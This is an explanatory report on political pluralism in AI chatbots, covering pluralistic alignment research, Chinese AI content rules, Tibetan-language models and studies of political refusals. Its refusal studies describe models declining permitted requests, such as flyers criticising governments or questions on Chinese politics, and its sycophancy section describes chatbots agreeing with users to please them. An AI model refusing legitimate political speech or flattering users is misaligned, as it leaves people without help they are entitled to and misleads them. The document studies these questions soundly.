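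Voluntary cooperation is most likely among companies that already want a reputation for being even-handed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Gab would gain nothing from training Arya on the general public's preferences, since it sells Arya as an alternative to them. A voluntary scheme could therefore keep the mainstream chatbots close together, as the broadcast networks were, but leave the most partisan ones free to adapt to their own users' preferences.

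## Does a market of different models represent different values?

If partisan chatbots adapt to their own users, the market could offer many different answers. Supporters of having many models hope this variety will bring pluralism, meaning that people with different values can find them represented in the AI they use. But ten chatbots could disagree about everything and all leave out a view that millions of people hold.

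### Pluralism in a single model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways one model could be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

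An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out every reasonable answer, so each resident reads the case for all three. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. Residents learn a lot from such a model but may wrongly conclude that the three positions are equally popular or equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

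A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from a perspective that the user specifies. For example, a resident could ask it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. This helps people who know what they value more than those who are undecided. The model can also rely on stereotypes, such as assuming that every wheelchair user opposes car-free streets.

A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as people do. For a question *x* and a group *g*, this means that

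*P*(model answers *y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*(a person answers *y* | *x*, *g*).

If 100 residents asked the model about the streets, it would tell about 50 that the city should expand them broadly, 30 that the city should allow exemptions and 20 that the city should change nothing. That is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice because the view each resident hears depends on chance.

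Post-training seems to make models less pluralistic, in the sense that their answers match the spread of people's answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two match exactly. The distance between Google's Gemma and Americans was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 afterwards. The distance between Americans and Japanese people is only 0.26. Post-training probably has this effect because it teaches a model to prefer one answer, while people's answers vary. The models tested are old and the questions were multiple-choice, so the figures may not describe today's chatbots in conversation.

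A model can match a whole population's answers perfectly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups' answers still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Anyone who says that a model represents a country therefore needs to check the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none meeting their criteria that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

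### Pluralism across many models

Now suppose three companies each sell a model that gives only one of the three answers about car-free streets. If residents choose the model they agree with, the companies' market shares will match the split of opinion in the city, and everyone will have a model that represents them. But each resident will hear only one answer, unlike users of a single model that sets out all three.

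*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls to argue that real conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate. A chatbot should therefore not simply agree when a user states a contested view. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a good reason or to please them. Chatbots that each agreed with their own customers would fail this standard, even if the market as a whole reflected the population's range of values.

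A market can still serve people better than any company in it intends to. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show this with a mathematical model in which each company wants to steer users towards certain choices. Suppose that one company gains when patients choose effective drugs and another gains when they choose cheap ones. A patient who cares about both has interests of the form

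*u* = *λ*₁*v*₁ + *λ*₂*v*₂,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two companies' interests in that patient's choice, and neither *λ* is negative. If the patient is getting poor advice, better advice would raise *u*, so it must also raise *v*₁ or *v*₂. At least one company would then gain by offering it. Collina and colleagues prove that, under this kind of condition, each user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the companies share.

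The proof works only if companies can treat each user differently. A company that must offer everyone the same model, as it does when it publishes the weights, may withhold useful information from all its users because some would act on it in ways the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which every company does this and nobody learns anything useful. In this theory, personalization makes competition work better, although it can also hide slant from users.

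The theory assumes that users try the models and pick the one that helps them most, but Grok's appeal to Republicans seems to depend a lot on its owner. The theory also doesn't cover people whose interests don't match any mixture of the companies' interests. Collina and colleagues tested their condition on American survey data and found that it held approximately. Adding models helped, but some demographic groups were harder to serve than others.

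### Who gets a model

A group can also lack a model of its own because it is small or poor, or has little writing in digital form. Tibetan, for example, has roughly six million speakers. If 1% of them used a Tibetan chatbot, and each brought in $5 a year more than they cost to serve, the developer would have $300,000 a year to spend. That is slightly more than Votee AI says its Cantonese model cost, but about a hundredth of what Z.ai probably spent on its final training runs. It would be enough to adapt an existing model to Tibetan, but not to build a strong one from scratch.

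Tibetan speakers have at least two models. The Lhasa company Choknor launched one of them, DeepZang, in March 2026. It works in Tibetan, Chinese and English, and the company has collected nearly 70 million entries of parallel text (passages matched with their translations), according to Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026). In the state-run China Daily, Guo and Nyima's *DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (2026) presents the model as useful in education and public services. Tibetans outside China can see the appeal too. Passang's commentary *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI* (2026) calls it "welcome and necessary" on its face.

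DeepZang also has a political purpose. Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026) reports that the chairman of DeepZang's company said it would help in "preventing the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values". *Deepzang* (2026) reproduces an answer from the model that calls the Dalai Lama a hypocrite and an instrument of "anti-China forces". An advocacy group's analysis with the same main title, International Campaign for Tibet's *Deepzang*, cites as a precedent Yongzin, a Tibetan search engine launched in 2016 that was also promoted as a way to preserve Tibetan culture but followed the official line on sensitive subjects.

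The other model comes from Tibetans in exile. Geshe Lobsang Monlam, a scholar and programmer, built it with a small team to work with Tibetan history, grammar and Buddhist texts. Its website shows pictures of the Dalai Lama, according to StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam vs China's DeepZang*. This small language therefore has models with opposing outlooks, but the pluralism is limited because a Tibetan in India can choose between them far more freely than a Tibetan in Lhasa. Even in India, someone who wants full independence, rather than the autonomy the Dalai Lama seeks, may find that neither model represents their views.

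A model in one's own language can even be a disadvantage. The Australian think tank ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how China uses language models to automate censorship and surveillance. According to StratNews Global, the report found that the state is funding models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people say in those languages. Counting the languages that have their own models would wrongly include these as gains for minorities.

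### When the government decides what the nation's values are

Governments that want AI to reflect national values rarely explain who decides what those values are. In November 2023, Vladimir Putin complained that Western models ignore Russian culture and called their dominance in Russia dangerous. The complaint may be partly fair, but a Russian model could reflect the Kremlin's views, the majority's, or a mix that includes the views of people who oppose the government.

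Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires public AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with content that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Chinese users can therefore choose from hundreds of services, but the same legal limits on content about the government apply to all of them.

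A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these principles into tests. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of these risks. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The suggested test materials include a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and at least 500 questions that a model must refuse.

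They also include at least 500 questions that a model must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore has to give answers the authorities will accept, and its developer can't pass by making it avoid politics. The standard's translators say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the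 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three leading Chinese chatbots gave no information about him.

Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove regulation caused these answers, but they rule out some other explanations as the full cause. If Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done much worse on less sensitive political questions, but the gap there was far smaller. If the cause were Chinese training text, asking in English should have removed most of the difference, but it didn't. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its openness.

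*The 3 AI Problem* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that DeepSeek is often socially liberal on issues where the Chinese government has no official position, which is consistent with Haslett and colleagues' results. So a Chinese critic of the Communist Party and a Chinese traditionalist who disapproves of divorce may both feel that "national" AI doesn't represent their views.

Elected governments can also overlook people. India's Chariot speech model, for example, leaves out Urdu. Peek and Zargham (2024) propose in *American Principles for AI Policy* that American policy set only the outer limits and let many institutions build different kinds of AI within them. They argue that a single set of values imposed from above would produce a "monoculture". Their approach would protect dissenters better than a list of approved opinions, but groups too small or poor to build their own AI would still need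 help.

### Where else dissenters can turn

People who dislike their national model may be able to use a foreign one, depending on what their government blocks and how easily they can get around the blocks. Article 20 of China's rules, for example, requires the authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

Models built in other countries can also reflect a government's restrictions on speech. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such restrictions applied. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused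 to write a flyer against Thailand's king, for example, it cited the country's law against insulting the monarchy.

The Board used few prompts and can't determine the cause. Some models said that criticism might put the user in danger, which is a reasonable concern for someone in Bangkok but not for someone in Sydney. Training text may also contribute. Fortune (2026) describes research in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A government that fills the web with its own material can thus influence models it doesn't control.

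Minorities can also adapt a model with open weights without anyone's permission. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with others trained for particular communities. A community would have to supply only its own model, rather than compete with ChatGPT at everything. But another model merges the contributions into one answer, so whoever runs that model has a lot of influence over which views the answer includes.

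Defenders of national models can also point out that relying on one global model would impose values too. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree on them, and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to Germany's, with a correlation of 0.86, and furthest from Libya's, at 0.28. The United States ranked only 14th. When Pourdavood rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice and added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria", Claude adjusted its tone but not its position.

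On most of the questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. But Pourdavood compared a single model with national averages, which can make Claude's views look more unusual than they are. If half of a country's people rate the acceptability of divorce 10 out of 10 and half rate it 4, the average is 7, and a model that answers 10 looks extreme even though it agrees with half the population. Claude's failure to adapt to the user's country is stronger evidence that one default can't represent everyone.

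### Giving people a say in the design

If neither a company nor a government can be trusted to decide whose values count, the people affected could help decide. Pourdavood describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a model's constitution through Polis, an online tool for collective deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own constitution. Pourdavood wants people from all over the world to help write such constitutions.

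Organizers would then have to decide how to weigh people's views. If they chose 1,000 people in proportion to the world's population, around 350 would live in India or China, and on average fewer than one would speak Tibetan. Giving every country the same number of seats would help Iceland but not Tibetans, who have no state.

The rule for combining people's views matters as much as who takes part. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that score a proposal as

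[(*u*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*)),

where *u* is how much each of the *n* participants likes it, and a higher *α* gives more weight to those who like it least. Suppose nine people rate one draft constitution 0.8 and the tenth rates it 0.1, while all ten rate another draft 0.6. With *α* = 0, which is the ordinary average, the first draft wins by 0.73 to 0.60. With *α* = 2, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.47. No technical test can say which *α* is right, because the choice depends on how much a majority should give up for a minority.

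In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that even a fair count of opinions would not be enough, because designers decide which issues people are asked about. For example, a city's designers might build a model that treats car-free streets as a matter of traffic, trade and air quality. A survey about how to balance those three would not show that some residents care most about getting to a mosque or a clinic. Mushkani wants affected people to have standing in the process, including the power to have such categories revised. The proposed framework is preliminary and based partly on 11 expert interviews and three cases of AI in cities.

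*Measuring What Matters* (2025) likewise defines pluralism by whether affected people can shape a system's objectives, constraints and outcomes. Its index rates developers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. By this standard, a developer that speaks for Tibetans without letting them influence the model isn't pluralistic, even if its chatbot is fluent in Tibetan. Project Tapestry would give its partners more influence than most developers do, but the partners are institutions, so a minority's influence would depend on whether one of them included it.

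### What all models might have in common

Pluralism also needs limits. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers should rule out some viewpoints, such as hate speech, and a model that matched a population exactly would repeat that population's most harmful opinions. Factual accuracy and safety are the obvious candidates for rules that every model should follow, whatever its values, though agreeing on either is harder than it sounds.

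China's standard already requires accuracy. It bans "false and harmful information" and requires developers to make answers fit scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". A common accuracy rule would therefore have to cover only claims that outsiders can check. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and a model that calls him a Japanese scientist is wrong under any set of values. An accuracy rule can't settle whether Taiwan is a country, because that is partly a dispute about what makes something a country, but it could require a model to report correctly who governs the island.

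"Safety" can mean nearly opposite things. In the Chinese standard, it includes protecting the socialist system from subversion. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that it should include protecting people from their governments. Governments are more likely to agree on narrow limits, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, because these weapons threaten all of them. The case for making limits universal is also strongest here, because a single model without them could endanger people who never chose to use it.

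European law doesn't yet provide a model for broader rules. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and deploy AI, while its Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other risks on large platforms. Lawmakers didn't design either law with chatbots' possible influence on citizens' political views in mind, so both address slant only indirectly. Kuenzler and Schmid recommend more competition and continuing oversight of how companies design the technology. This would avoid having officials judge individual opinions, the practice that makes China's approach dangerous to dissenters.

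The Oversight Board proposes international human rights law as a shared standard. It has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's constitution because states negotiated it, and it specifically protects political criticism. However, China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on political rights, and Saudi Arabia hasn't joined it. Under the UN's principles for business, companies should respect human rights even where local law conflicts with them, but the principles aren't binding, and a Chinese developer that followed them instead of Article 4 could lose its licence to operate.

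The Board also recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. People who disagree about the Thai monarchy could agree to this, since it doesn't require a model to take either side. Companies could adopt it without waiting for a treaty, and outsiders could test whether they had. It would be hardest to introduce in countries with strict censorship, because telling users that a chatbot is withholding information about Liu Xiaobo would reveal that the information exists.
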